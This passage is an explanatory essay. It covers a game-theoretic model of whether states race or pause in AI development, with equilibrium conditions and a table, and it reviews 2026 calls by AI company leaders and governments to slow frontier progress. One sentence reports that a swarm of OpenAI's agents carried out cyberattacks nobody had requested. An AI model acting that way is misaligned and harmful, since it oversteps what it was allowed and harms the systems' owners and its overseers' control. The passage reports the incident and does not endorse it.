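Suppose two states are equal and the winner gets everything, so that W is 1. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). When C is 1, this is 0.57, so the state races. When C is 3, it is 0.33, so the state keeps the pause as long as its rival does. If its rival is already racing, its expected payoff is −0.19 from pausing alone and −0.03 from racing, so it races too. A joint pause and a race are therefore both stable when C is 3,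 and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do.

More generally, let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. A state keeps to a joint pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1,

and pauses even against a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

These two conditions produce four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. The table applies their formulas to three sizes of lead, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

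| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same | Both race (Preemption) | Either both race or both pause (Trust) | Leader pauses, laggard races (Subversion) | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% (lead of 0.1) | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% (lead of 0.2) | C below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

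In the Trust case, inspections and hotlines can turn a race into a pause, because each state wants to stop if the other does. They don't help in the Preemption case, where at least one state (the laggard, if there is one) would race even if it knew the other had stopped. If the loser received more of the benefits, so that W fell to 0.7, equal states could sustain a joint pause at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty σ has nearly the same effect, because sprinting is then less likely to bring victory. A pause could also become possible if leaders came to see a loss of control as worse.

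If leaders believed there was a 15 percent chance of everyone dying, most would surely put C well above 9, and the model predicts that they would pause without needing to trust each other. They haven't paused, which suggests that they don't believe the number or that something outside the model drives their decisions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model treats each country as a single player, although politicians facing an election may have other priorities.

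The 15 percent is a judgment. Roussel and colleagues set it above the median forecast for extinction, around 5 percent, because survey respondents give higher odds for catastrophe in a broader sense. The model uses the same 0.15 for both the danger of racing and the speed racing brings, so raising it to 0.2 has a mixed effect. At 0.2, two equal states can sustain a joint pause at a C of 1.2, but neither would pause while the other raced unless C was almost 12.

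The most important assumption is that a pause removes the danger completely. If a pause only halved the risk, to 7.5 percent, equal states would keep to a joint pause only if C were at least 3.8, rather than 1.6. Slow safety research therefore makes a pause less useful and harder to agree on.

Roussel and colleagues think leaders are becoming more worried. They cite polls, the safety institutes that several governments have set up, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This is weak evidence about how states would act in a race, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

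### Moves to slow down in 2026

The heads of the leading companies began to call for a slowdown in September 2026. In his first essay that month, Amodei called for one because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a deal with China. Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to letting in outside evaluators.

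Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's call to slow AI development, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). Musk had said in July that people probably shouldn't press a stop button, which is compatible with supporting Amodei's plan because the plan does not halt training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and asked whether the industry should police itself.

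Governments have been more hesitant. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes mixed reactions from policymakers. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties. Britain's prime minister promised on 22 September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems, though AISI says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. According to Amodei, it has also backed measures similar to his evaluators in an accord on superintelligence.

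In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation including a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

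Anthropic and OpenAI now share data on how fast their models are improving, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (8 December 2026). They have not agreed on how to measure the improvement or when it should make them slow down.
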